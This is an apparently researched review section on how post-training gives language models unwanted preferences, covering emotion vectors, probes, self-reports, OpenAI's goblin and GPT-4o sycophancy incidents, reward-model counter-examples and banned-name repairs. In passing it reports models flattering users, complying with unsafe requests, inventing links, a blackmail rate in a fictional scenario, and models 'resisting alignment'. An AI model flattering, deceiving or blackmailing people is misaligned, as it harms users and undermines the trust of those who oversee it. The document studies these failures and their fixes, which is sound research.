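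Patterns of activity that represent concepts in a pretrained model usually represent the same concepts after post-training. Some patterns are active when people in ordinary text are sarcastic or sycophantic, and when researchers add these patterns to the assistant's activations, it behaves the same way. The shared preference vectors in Gemma are consistent with these findings, but the separate representation in the fine-tuned Qwen is less so.

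The account could explain some of the preferences in earlier experiments. In Parikh's study, base models already favoured less famous brands when a sentence was worded as advice. Post-training may select a character who gives expert advice, and such characters tend to recommend those brands. It is less clear how the account explains subliminal learning, since no reader could tell from a list of numbers what sort of character wrote it. The account also does little to explain a habit of choosing the first option. Marks and colleagues are themselves unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour it covers. A persona can also explain almost any preference after the fact, so the account is most useful where it predicts how training will generalise.

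### Emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Gilg and colleagues fitted their vector to a model's choices. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic found vectors that predict preferences without using any choices. They started with 171 words for emotions, and for each one, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 1,200 short stories about a character who felt that emotion. The researchers averaged the activations over the stories for each emotion, subtracted the average over all emotions, and removed components that were prominent in emotionally neutral text. The resulting emotion vector represents the concept of an emotion and does not imply that the model feels it.

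They then wrote 64 activities and asked Claude which of two it would prefer, covering every pair in both orders. In the resulting Elo scores, being trusted with something important to someone scored 2,465, formatting data into tables 1,374, and helping to defraud elderly people 583. In separate prompts, they asked how Claude would feel about each activity and measured how strongly the emotion vectors were active on the words describing it. Across activities, the "blissful" vector's activity had a correlation of 0.71 with the Elo scores, and the "hostile" vector's had one of −0.74.

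The activities included some that were obviously pleasant and others that were obviously harmful, so any measure that distinguishes good from bad would correlate with Claude's choices. The researchers got stronger evidence from steering, adding an emotion vector to half of the activities and leaving the rest unchanged. "Blissful" raised the scores of the steered activities by 212 points on average, and "hostile" lowered them by 303. If two activities start with equal scores and only one is steered, a 212-point increase gives it a 77% chance of being picked, and a 303-point decrease gives it a 15% chance. Among the 35 vectors tested, those with a higher correlation with preference also tended to raise scores more when added (correlation 0.85).

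These effects are clear, but small compared with the gap of almost 1,900 points between the best and worst activities. They also concern stated preferences, because Claude did not have to carry out the activities it chose. Adding "hostile" to the words for an activity might also change how the model interprets the activity, as well as how much the model favours it. The same doubt applies to steering the tokens of a task in Gemma.

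Whose state an emotion vector describes also depends on where it is measured. On the user's words, emotion vectors tend to follow the user's apparent emotion, and at the start of the reply they follow the tone of the coming answer. When a user's message and the expected reply differed in emotion, the vectors' activation at these two points had a correlation of only 0.11. Sofroniew and colleagues found no lasting emotional state of the assistant in the vectors, so activation of the "blissful" vector on the word for an activity is best understood as an evaluation of that activity in its context.

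Outside researchers can't repeat this work on Claude because its parameters are not public. *Gemotions*, a project published with its code on Hugging Face, repeated much of the method on Gemma 4 31B. It found a similar arrangement of emotions, with near-synonyms such as "afraid" and "scared" pointing in almost the same direction and the main axis running from negative to positive. It did not test whether the vectors predict or change preferences. Its one steering experiment measured how often the model resorted to blackmail in a fictional scenario. The rate was 86% without steering, and ranged from 82% when calm was added to 91% when calm was subtracted. With 100 trials for each condition, these differences could be due to chance.

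Research on other open models comes closer to replicating the link with preference. Gilg and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Lu and colleagues that found a single axis in Qwen2.5 14B, running from bad or false to good or true. Steering the model along this axis changed its judgements of value, sentiment and truth. Together with Gemma's higher scores for true statements, this result suggests that at least some models use a general representation of good and bad when they make choices. But each group found its vector by a different method in a different model, and nobody has shown that the vectors represent the same thing.

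### Word order and the strength of a preference

Unlike choices between tasks, word order preferences can be compared with a correct answer in the training data. English speakers usually say "salt and pepper", though "pepper and salt" is equally grammatical, and the frequencies of the two orders show how strong the convention is. In *Behavioral and Representational Evidence of Binomial Ordering Preferences in Large Language Models*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied 75 such pairs in each of eight languages. They counted how often each order appeared in large collections of web text and compared its share with the probability that six open models gave it.

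On average, each model preferred the more common order in 73 to 79% of cases. The strength of the preference matched less well, as the model's probability for an order typically differed from its share in the text by 0.19 to 0.24. For example, if web writers use an order 70% of the time, a model that gives it a probability of 92% has the direction right but greatly exaggerates the preference. In theory, next-token prediction copies frequencies, so these errors show how far real models can be from that ideal. Part of the gap may also arise because the researchers counted orders in different text from what the models trained on.

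The network could still contain the information even if its output doesn't reflect it. The researchers defined the strength of a convention as the distance between an order's share and 50%, and trained a probe to predict it from the activations of Qwen3 4B. They kept all translations of a pair together in either the training or the test data, so the probe could not learn a pair in one language and recognise it in another. In the best layer, the predicted ranking had a correlation of 0.576 with the real one. A simpler probe that used about 12 of the 2,560 numbers for each token reached 0.522.

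The evidence does not fully support the researchers' conclusion that the model has learned the strength of these conventions as an abstract concept. With the same settings as the simpler probe, the first layer already gave a correlation of 0.367, so much of the information is available before the network has done much processing. The researchers also trained the probe on all eight languages at once, and conventions in Chinese and Japanese are much more extreme than in the others. A probe that only recognised the language could therefore predict part of the variation, and grouping the translations doesn't prevent this. Separate correlations within each language would show how well the probe predicts differences that language alone doesn't explain.

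Steering with the probe's weights mostly weakened the model's preferences, making rare orders more likely and common ones less likely. Adding large amounts of the vector flattened preferences in several languages, and subtracting it also weakened the preference for "men and women". If the vector represented the strength of a preference, adding and subtracting it should have opposite effects, so this looks more like a general disturbance than a control for strength. A comparison with random vectors, like the one for Gemma's task choices, would help decide between the two explanations.

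### Asking the model about its preferences

Asking a model what it prefers is far easier than examining its internals, but the answers are hard to trust because a model can describe the preferences people expect an assistant to have. In Khan, Amani and colleagues' tests involving news sources, for example, models' direct answers often did not match their choices. To test self-reports properly, researchers need models whose preferences they already know.

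Researchers can create a preference by fine-tuning, then check whether the model reports it. *Tell me about yourself* (Betley and colleagues, 2025) did this with broad tendencies such as seeking or avoiding risk. According to *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025), the models could describe their new tendency fairly accurately with no examples of it in the prompt. But training a model to take risks may also make it more likely to call itself a risk-taker, whether or not it has any access to how it makes decisions. There are also only a few possible answers, so a correct report may not contain much information.

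Plunkett and colleagues therefore gave GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini preferences that were much harder to guess. They invented 100 choosers, each with a different kind of decision. Macbeth, for example, was always shopping for a condo. Each decision was between two options that differed in five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height, and each attribute had a random weight between −100 and +100. The chooser multiplied each attribute's value by its weight, added the results, and picked the option with the higher total. With weights of +60 for ceiling height and −30 for walkability, a condo with values of 1 and 0.5 scores 45 and beats one with values of 0.5 and 0, which scores 30. The models trained on 50 choices by each chooser but never saw the weights.

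After training, each model made 50 new choices for each chooser, and the researchers used these choices to estimate the weights the model was using. The estimates correlated with the intended weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini. In separate conversations, the researchers asked the model to imagine making such a decision and report how heavily it weighed each attribute. The table gives the correlation between the reported and estimated weights.

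| Model giving the report | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| After preference training | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After training on accurate reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The first row rules out common sense as the explanation, because the original models could not guess the weights. The models also couldn't work them out by looking back at their choices, since the choices and the reports were in separate conversations. For the last row, the researchers showed each model the correct weights for half the choosers and tested it on the other half, so it could not have memorised the answers. The researchers report that this training also improved the models' descriptions of preferences they had before the experiment.

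Correlations of 0.5 and 0.75 account for about 25% and 56% of the variation in the weights. The true accuracy may be a little higher, because 50 choices give only a rough estimate of five weights. Even so, such a report would often mislead a user about a particular attribute.

It is also unclear how the models produce their reports. Plunkett and colleagues call their prompts "introspection" prompts but take no position on whether the models introspect. A model might work out what it would choose in a few imagined cases and infer the weights from those choices. It might also have learned facts about a character called Macbeth during training, in which case its report describes the character as a reader would describe someone in a novel. If an assistant's preferences are those of a persona, describing a character may be all that any self-report can do, but an accurate description would still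 be useful.

Some evidence suggests that models have better access to their own workings than an outsider has. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to describe what their internal features represent, how their activations affect one another and which input words influence the output. A model trained to explain itself generally did better than a different model trained to explain it, even when the other model was considerably more capable. The study didn't test preferences, and the training depended on correct answers from existing methods for analysing networks.

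The same dependence limits self-reports as a way to discover preferences. Plunkett and colleagues could score each report because they had put the preference in the model themselves. For a preference that arose unnoticed in training, such as a liking for a particular shop, a developer would still have to compare the report with the model's choices. SALVE, which recovers hidden prompts from training data, checks its descriptions by keeping only the ones that make the data easier to predict. A developer could check a self-report in a similar way, by giving the description to a model without the preference and testing whether it then makes the same choices as the original model.

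## Attempts to remove unwanted preferences

Once developers find an unwanted preference, they have to remove it without damaging the model's abilities. They seldom publish details of how they do this, but OpenAI has described two cases.

### A reward that favoured goblins

In November 2025, after OpenAI launched GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. Staff began checking its answers for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had noticed the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked them to check for those too. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52%.

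The rise was larger with GPT-5.4, and mentions of "goblin" were concentrated in one of the personalities that ChatGPT users could choose. This personality, called Nerdy, used a system prompt that asked for playful language. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions, so the word appeared about 78 times as often per response with Nerdy as without it.

The prompt explained some of this, but not why mentions kept rising from one model to the next. OpenAI suspected the RL stage. It used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers from RL that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that did not. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it tended to score the answers with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets. Those answers may also have been more playful in other ways, so the reward may have favoured playfulness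 rather than the words themselves, though RL would make the words more common in either case.

This reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present. But as mentions of goblins rose in answers with the prompt, they rose by nearly the same proportion in answers without it. The model uses the same parameters for both, so training that makes it mention goblins more often after one prompt can have the same effect after others.

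OpenAI also describes a feedback loop. Playful answers earn higher rewards, and some of them mention goblins, so the model mentions goblins more often during RL. Developers then reuse some of the model's answers as SFT examples, which strengthens the habit. A search of GPT-5.5's SFT data found many examples that mentioned goblins and gremlins. Mentioning raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had also become a tic, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

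OpenAI began by retiring the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, after which GPT-5.4 Thinking mentioned goblins and gremlins less often. It also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, which had started training before anyone found the cause. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI therefore added an instruction against mentioning them to the developer prompt in Codex, which suppresses the habit without changing the parameters that produce it. It also published a command that removes the instruction for users who like the goblins.

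### Flattery from a combination of changes

A year earlier, OpenAI had withdrawn an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive actions. The company completed the release on 25 April 2025 and began reversing it three days later.

The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. User ratings can favour agreeable answers, so the new reward probably contributed to the sycophancy.

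An invented example shows how changes that seem harmless when tested separately can together make a model more flattering. Suppose the main reward scores a frank answer 1 point above a flattering one, and each of three changes gives the flattering answer 0.4 points. The frank answer still leads by 0.6 after one change and by 0.2 after two, but all three put the flattering answer ahead by 0.2. With a KL penalty weight of β = 0.1, ideal tuning would then multiply the original model's odds of flattery by exp(2), or about 7.

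OpenAI's tests did not catch the flattery either. The standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and launched the update anyway. Goblins were easier to find because staff could count how often the word "goblin" appeared, whereas an answer can be flattering without using any particular word.

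The repair was faster, though, because OpenAI still had the previous version. It changed the system prompt late on Sunday to reduce the flattery, then began restoring the old model on Monday, which took about 24 hours. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy and to treat concerns about behaviour as grounds for blocking a release, even when the measurements look good.

### What a developer's own account can establish

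Only OpenAI could have supplied most of these facts. Outsiders can count goblins in the answers they receive, but they cannot see which personality other users chose, how a reward scored an answer or what the supervised fine-tuning data contained. OpenAI's accounts are good evidence about the order of events, and its admission that it overruled its testers is more credible because it makes the company look bad.

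OpenAI's accounts are weaker evidence about causes. The audit shows that the Nerdy reward favoured creature words, and the model mentioned creatures more often during training with that reward. To prove that the reward caused the increase, OpenAI would have to repeat the training without it, and the company reports no such run. It also does not measure how much the feedback loop contributed or give figures for a model trained entirely after the repairs. The GPT-4o explanation is more tentative still because it does not separate the effects of the changes.

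A developer also decides how much to publish. OpenAI's first post on the flattery, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, mainly promised better training techniques, system prompts and guardrails. Willison (2025), who writes about software, had called that post "relatively thin". He welcomed the longer account that followed and compared it to a good post-mortem of a service outage. Researchers who work with open models and data can run the missing comparisons.

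### Counter-examples for reward models

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested whether reward models rely too much on five superficial features: length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. For each feature, they took 100 questions and had a language model rewrite an answer to each one to exaggerate the feature, then rewrite the result to remove it. They compared the two rewrites, instead of comparing one with the original answer, because rewriting can itself change an answer's quality. Three people judged each pair, and the researchers used the majority judgment.

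Four reward models trained on the Skywork preference dataset disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs, compared with about 50% expected by chance. On jargon and vagueness, they disagreed more often than chance. They disagreed least on lists, because they strongly favoured them and so did people. A strong preference for a feature therefore doesn't by itself show that a reward model is wrong. Three commercial models acting as judges chose the sycophantic answer about 75 to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

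The researchers then looked for the same features in 2,500 of the Skywork training pairs. When only one answer used a list, it was chosen 65.5% of the time, and when only one used jargon, it was chosen 54.4% of the time. A reward model could still learn a shortcut from such small imbalances. In the rewritten pairs, the presence of a feature had an average correlation of +0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's.

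Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to weaken the shortcut with counter-examples. They took pairs in which neither answer had the feature and had GPT-4o rewrite the rejected answer to include it, leaving the chosen answer unchanged. They then fine-tuned the reward models on these pairs, along with ordinary pairs from Chatbot Arena to keep the data from becoming too unusual. The table shows the change in the reward models' disagreement with people.

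| Feature | Change in disagreement, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.8 |
| Jargon | −17.1 |
| Length | −3.4 |
| Sycophancy | +3.8 |
| List formatting | +4.7 |

Average disagreement fell to 32.5%, almost entirely because the reward models disagreed less with people about vagueness and jargon. Disagreement rose for sycophancy and lists, which the researchers attribute to overcorrection. The models had already favoured sycophantic answers less often than people did, and lists about as often, so training against these features moved them away from human judgement. Whether that is a failure depends on the goal, since a developer who thinks people reward flattery too readily may want a reward model that disagrees with them.

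The reward models lost little general ability, since their average scores on RewardBench hardly changed. But the researchers acknowledge that the benchmark is a coarse measure, and the questions were all single-turn and in English. The experiment also measured the reward models' choices, not the answers of a model trained on their scores.

### Finding the lessons before training

Counter-examples work only for features that a developer has already thought of. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) tried to find unwanted lessons in preference data before training on it. They used Dolci, a public dataset used in training OLMo 3, and a Llama 3.1 8B model trained on Dolci with SFT.

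The researchers mainly used a sparse autoencoder, a network that approximates each activation vector as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary. Many of these directions, called features, respond to a recognisable kind of content, such as religious discussion or refusals. The researchers grouped features that tend to be active together and measured how much more active each group was in chosen answers than in rejected ones.

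They then compared this difference in one part of the data with the difference in the rest. Suppose a group of features for flattery is 0.3 units more active in chosen answers to physics questions, but 0.1 units more active in chosen answers to other questions. The group's score for physics is 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2. The subtraction removes effects common to the whole dataset, such as chosen answers activating more features because they are longer.

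The researchers checked the predictions by training the model with DPO and measuring how its answers changed. Predictions for broad groups of similar answers accounted for 90% of the variation in the changes. Predictions for particular kinds of prompt accounted for 58%, partly because many of these prompt groups made up only about 0.1% of the data. The test used prompts from Dolci itself, so accuracy on unfamiliar prompts could be lower.

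The search found examples that rewarded compliance with unsafe requests, and after DPO the model was worse at resisting such requests in tests. The search also found that DPO made the model more flattering about users' physics theories, more willing to write questionable fan fiction and better at recognising which benchmark a question came from. The model also became more likely to add links on sensitive topics, and these were almost always invented.

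### Four ways to cancel a lesson

Bhalla and colleagues treat a reward as a sum of terms, one for each concept that it favours. If s(y) measures how strongly answer y expresses an unwanted concept, a developer can subtract it:

r′(y) = r(y) − λ s(y).

Suppose using emojis adds 0.3 to an answer's reward and β = 0.1. The ideal tuned model then multiplies the odds of an emoji answer by exp(3), or about 20. If s is 1 for answers with emojis and 0 for others, λ = 0.3 cancels the effect. A λ of 0.5 would reduce the odds to about 14% of their original value. This method, reward shaping, can therefore reverse a preference as well as prevent it. A negative λ strengthens a preference the developer wants.

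Three other methods have the same aim. Data filtering removes examples or individual tokens that express the concept. Activation steering adds the concept's direction to the activations during training, so the model already produces the concept and the parameters need to change less. Inoculation prompting replaces the direction with a prompt instructing the model to produce the concept. After training, the developer removes the direction or the prompt, and the model should no longer favour the concept.

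The researchers first planted five traits, including cheerfulness, overconfidence and a habit of mentioning goblins, by altering the data for 5% of the prompts in both SFT and DPO. The model trained on the goblin data mentioned goblins in about half of its answers to prompts from OLMES, a collection of general ability tests. All four methods could greatly reduce planted traits. Token filtering was the least reliable for broad traits such as overconfidence, which no particular words express. This test was relatively easy because the researchers knew each trait and could compute a direction from examples they had made.

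They next tried to stop DPO from increasing five formatting habits that a program could count exactly (bold text, tables, emojis, horizontal lines and em dashes). Token filtering and reward shaping worked best, generally bringing the habits back to near their pre-DPO rates with little loss on OLMES. But interventions aimed at one habit also reduced the others, since many of the detectors responded to decorated text in general. Features from the sparse autoencoder were more specific, but using them removed less of the target habit, perhaps because the autoencoder splits a concept such as bold text into several features.

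### Refusals and sycophancy

Restoring the lost refusals was a harder test, because a method also had to avoid making the model refuse harmless requests. Bhalla and colleagues tested four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Reward shaping was the only method that fairly consistently increased refusals of harmful requests without also increasing refusals of harmless ones, and it kept much of the accuracy gained during DPO. Filtering can only remove training examples that weaken refusals, while reward shaping with a larger λ can raise refusals above their original level. Inoculation prompting gave no consistent improvement, so the researchers left it out of the comparison.

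The researchers first used activation steering on the chosen answers during training, but the refusal direction unexpectedly had less influence on the model afterwards. They suspect that training had adjusted the parameters to counteract the steering. Steering the rejected answers instead worked better and left the direction more usable.

The narrow lessons were the hardest to remove. The best method reduced all four on average, but only the reduction in invented links was statistically reliable. Filtering the questionable fan fiction out of the DPO data did not fully stop DPO from increasing it, and the SFT data contained a larger group of such examples. Other DPO examples that encouraged fan fiction in general may also have strengthened the questionable kind.

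The method barely reduced general sycophancy. The model already scored high after SFT, and DPO changed the score only slightly. Increasing λ brought the score back to about its level after SFT but no lower, and very large values of λ reduced scores on OLMES. This agrees with Yang and colleagues' finding that most sycophancy is present after SFT, though Blank and colleagues, using a narrower test, found that DPO greatly increased sycophancy in OLMo 3.

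A playful tone was much easier to strengthen. Playfulness rose steadily as the weight on the added reward increased, but general ability fell roughly in proportion.

### Suppressing one favourite promotes another

*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) examines what models choose instead when a favourite is removed. It looks at names such as Elara and Elias, which language models give to characters far more often than human writers do. The researchers generated 44,782 stories in four languages with 20 models, using eight strategies for choosing names.

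They measured the chance that two randomly chosen characters from a model's stories have the same name:

repetition = Σ cᵢ(cᵢ − 1) / (N(N − 1)),

where N is the number of characters and cᵢ is the number with name i. If four of ten characters are called Elara and the other six names are all different, repetition is (4 × 3)/(10 × 9), or 13%. The sum splits into a part for known favourites, which made up at least 2% of the model's original names, and a part for all other names. A repair that only replaces one favourite with another reduces the first part but increases the second.

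The table gives results for some of the strategies, averaged over 19 models. The list contained each model's own 20 most common names, which the model was told not to use.

| Strategy | Known favourites | Other names |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | 7.0% | 0.3% |
| List of 20 banned names | 0.2% | 1.4% |
| Reviewer model that requests changes | 0.2% | 0.8% |
| Tracking and rejecting repeated names | 0.0% | 0.4% |

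Given the list of banned names, Gemma 3 27B switched to Hemlock, which it used 44 times. Mozo Quesada and colleagues call this a balloon effect, because squeezing the distribution in one place makes it bulge in another. Some increase is expected because the banned names' probability must go to other names. If the banned names had 60% of the probability and the rest keep their relative shares, every remaining name becomes 2.5 times as likely, so a name with 4% rises to 10%.

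The list reduced repetition overall, since only about a sixth of the repetition removed from known favourites reappeared in other names. The researchers' averages therefore do not support their claim that the new names are just as concentrated. But the list also made the names less natural. The share that appeared in official records of real names fell from 52% to 20% in English and from 43% to 9% in German.

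A vague instruction to avoid clichéd names didn't help. Repetition rose in 13 of the 20 models, although the average increase could be due to chance. Even the specific list increased repetition in Llama 3.3 70B, from 2.8% to 8.1%. This model rarely named its characters without a repair, but with the list it named many more of them, calling 78 Zorvath and 73 Zephyrine.

A version of Gemma that other researchers had fine-tuned to avoid overused phrases and names also used its old favourites less, but new ones took their place. The underlying preference may be for a type of name, of which Elara is only the most likely example.

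The most successful strategy tracked names across stories. The model first writes a story with placeholders, then proposes five sets of names and gives each a probability, as in Verbalized Sampling. A program counts how often each name has appeared before. The soft version chooses set i with a probability proportional to

pᵢ · exp(−λsᵢ),

where pᵢ is the model's stated probability and sᵢ is the set's total score for repetition. The strict version takes the most probable set in which every name has a score below 2%, or the set with the lowest total if none qualifies.

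Repetition fell from 7.3% to 0.8% even without the penalty, so most of the gain came from choosing names separately from writing the story and asking for several options. Adding the penalty with λ = 10 reduced repetition to 0.5%, and the strict version reduced it to 0.4%. Without the penalty, one Qwen model still named 9 to 12% of its characters Elara throughout a run of 209 stories. The method needs no access to the model's parameters, but it uses 3.3 times as many tokens.

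Some of the strict version's repeated names went uncounted because it added surnames. Kaelen Voss and Kaelen Thorne, for example, counted as different names. When the researchers counted only first names, repetition rose from 0.4% to 1.0%. In a blind comparison with the original method, three readers, one of them an author of the paper, preferred the new names in 6 of 8 decided comparisons. The original stories were judged more creative in 7 of 10 decided comparisons. Both samples are too small to establish a difference.

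Developers could also change the training data. Mozo Quesada and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Hamilton and Mimno that traced one open model's stories about Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in its post-training data. Removing such stories could weaken the preference, but the results with banned names are a good reason to check what replaces it.

### Whether a correction lasts

A correction can also fade when developers train the model again. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) argues that tuned models tend to drift back towards what they learned in pretraining, a tendency it calls elasticity.

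They treat a language model as a way to compress text. A token that the model gives probability p takes −log₂ p bits to store, so a token with a probability of 1/2 takes one bit and one with a probability of 1/4 takes two. Minimising the training error therefore also minimises the length of the compressed data. A model of limited size cannot compress everything perfectly, and it saves more space overall by fitting a large dataset well than a small one.

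The theorem applies to a model pretrained on data D₁, tuned on a much smaller dataset D₂ and then trained on a still smaller amount of new data D₃. As D₃ grows, the model's fit to D₂ changes about |D₁|/|D₂| times as fast as its fit to D₁, up to a constant factor. If the pretraining data are 1,000 times larger than the tuning data, the effects of tuning should weaken roughly 1,000 times as fast as those of pretraining. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the weaker spring stretches more.

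The proof assumes a particular statistical distribution of the data and a model that compresses all three datasets together. Developers train on them one after another, so the most recent data can have much more influence than its size suggests. The theorem describes a possible mechanism, but the factor of 1,000 is not a prediction for real training.

In their first experiment, the researchers saved three successive checkpoints during SFT. They trained earlier checkpoints on answers from later ones, and later checkpoints on answers from earlier ones. Training later checkpoints on earlier answers gave a lower training error in all 27 comparisons, which covered three Llama models and three datasets. The gap was sometimes tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721. A lower error also doesn't prove that returning a model to an earlier state is easier than moving it forward, because the error depends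 partly on how varied the answers are. If earlier checkpoints produced more predictable answers, those answers would be easier for any model to imitate.

In the second experiment, Ji and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B on 1,000 to 10,000 positive film reviews or safe answers, then on 100 to 2,000 negative reviews or unsafe answers. Models trained on more of the first set started with better scores, but their scores fell faster and ended up lower. The decline later slowed, which the researchers interpret as the models approaching their pretrained state. Scores also fell faster at first in larger Qwen models (up to 7 billion parameters) and in versions of TinyLlama with more pretraining.

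These results show that a small amount of opposing data can quickly undo a correction. They are weaker evidence that models tend to return to their pretrained behaviour, because the negative reviews and unsafe answers directly teach the opposite of the correction. A better test would be to continue training on unrelated data and check whether the model returns to its original preference.

Later experiments support only part of the claim. In Liu and colleagues' opinion models, weakening the last training stage could bring back a preference that stage had reversed, but a second round of SFT could replace any earlier preference. Both the old and the new preferences came from fine-tuning, so this doesn't test the pull of pretraining. Models also lost refusals during DPO on Dolci, another case of later training undoing an earlier correction. Bhalla and colleagues found examples that taught compliance,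 so drift is not needed to explain that loss.

### Where each repair acts

The table compares one repair of each kind. The effects are not on a common scale, so they do not rank the methods.

| Place | Repair | Effect | Cost or limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Counter-examples (Bharadwaj and colleagues) | Disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5% | Two of five features got worse |
| Reward | Subtracting a concept's score (Bhalla and colleagues) | More refusals of harmful requests | High weights can reduce general ability |
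| Weights | Retraining towards a simulated citizens' assembly (Mazeika and colleagues) | Agreement rose from 73.2% to 90.6% | Test pairs reused outcomes from training |
| Activations | Steering task choices (Gilg and colleagues) | Up to 94 points in Gemma, at most 6 in Qwen | Must be active whenever the model runs |
| Prompt | List of banned names (Mozo Quesada and colleagues) | Repetition fell from 7.3% to 1.6% | New favourites and fewer real names |

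Fixing the training data or the reward can prevent a preference from forming, but it requires access to the training process and takes effect only in the next model. GPT-5.5 was already in training when OpenAI found the cause of the goblins, so it needed a prompt. Any user can use a prompt, and it works immediately, but the preference returns when the prompt is removed. Restoring earlier weights, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, removes the fault but also removes every improvement in the update.

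The best place to intervene also depends on how the preference appears in the data. Filtering works well for mentions of goblins, since a search can find the word. Rebalancing works well when the preference is for a shop's name, and it removed the preference for Amazon in Song and colleagues' experiment. Neither method has such a clear target when the signal is spread across the whole dataset, as with the sycophancy in OLMo 3. The developer would then have to change how the pairs are made, for example by no longer taking every chosen answer from a strong model and every rejected answer from a weak one.
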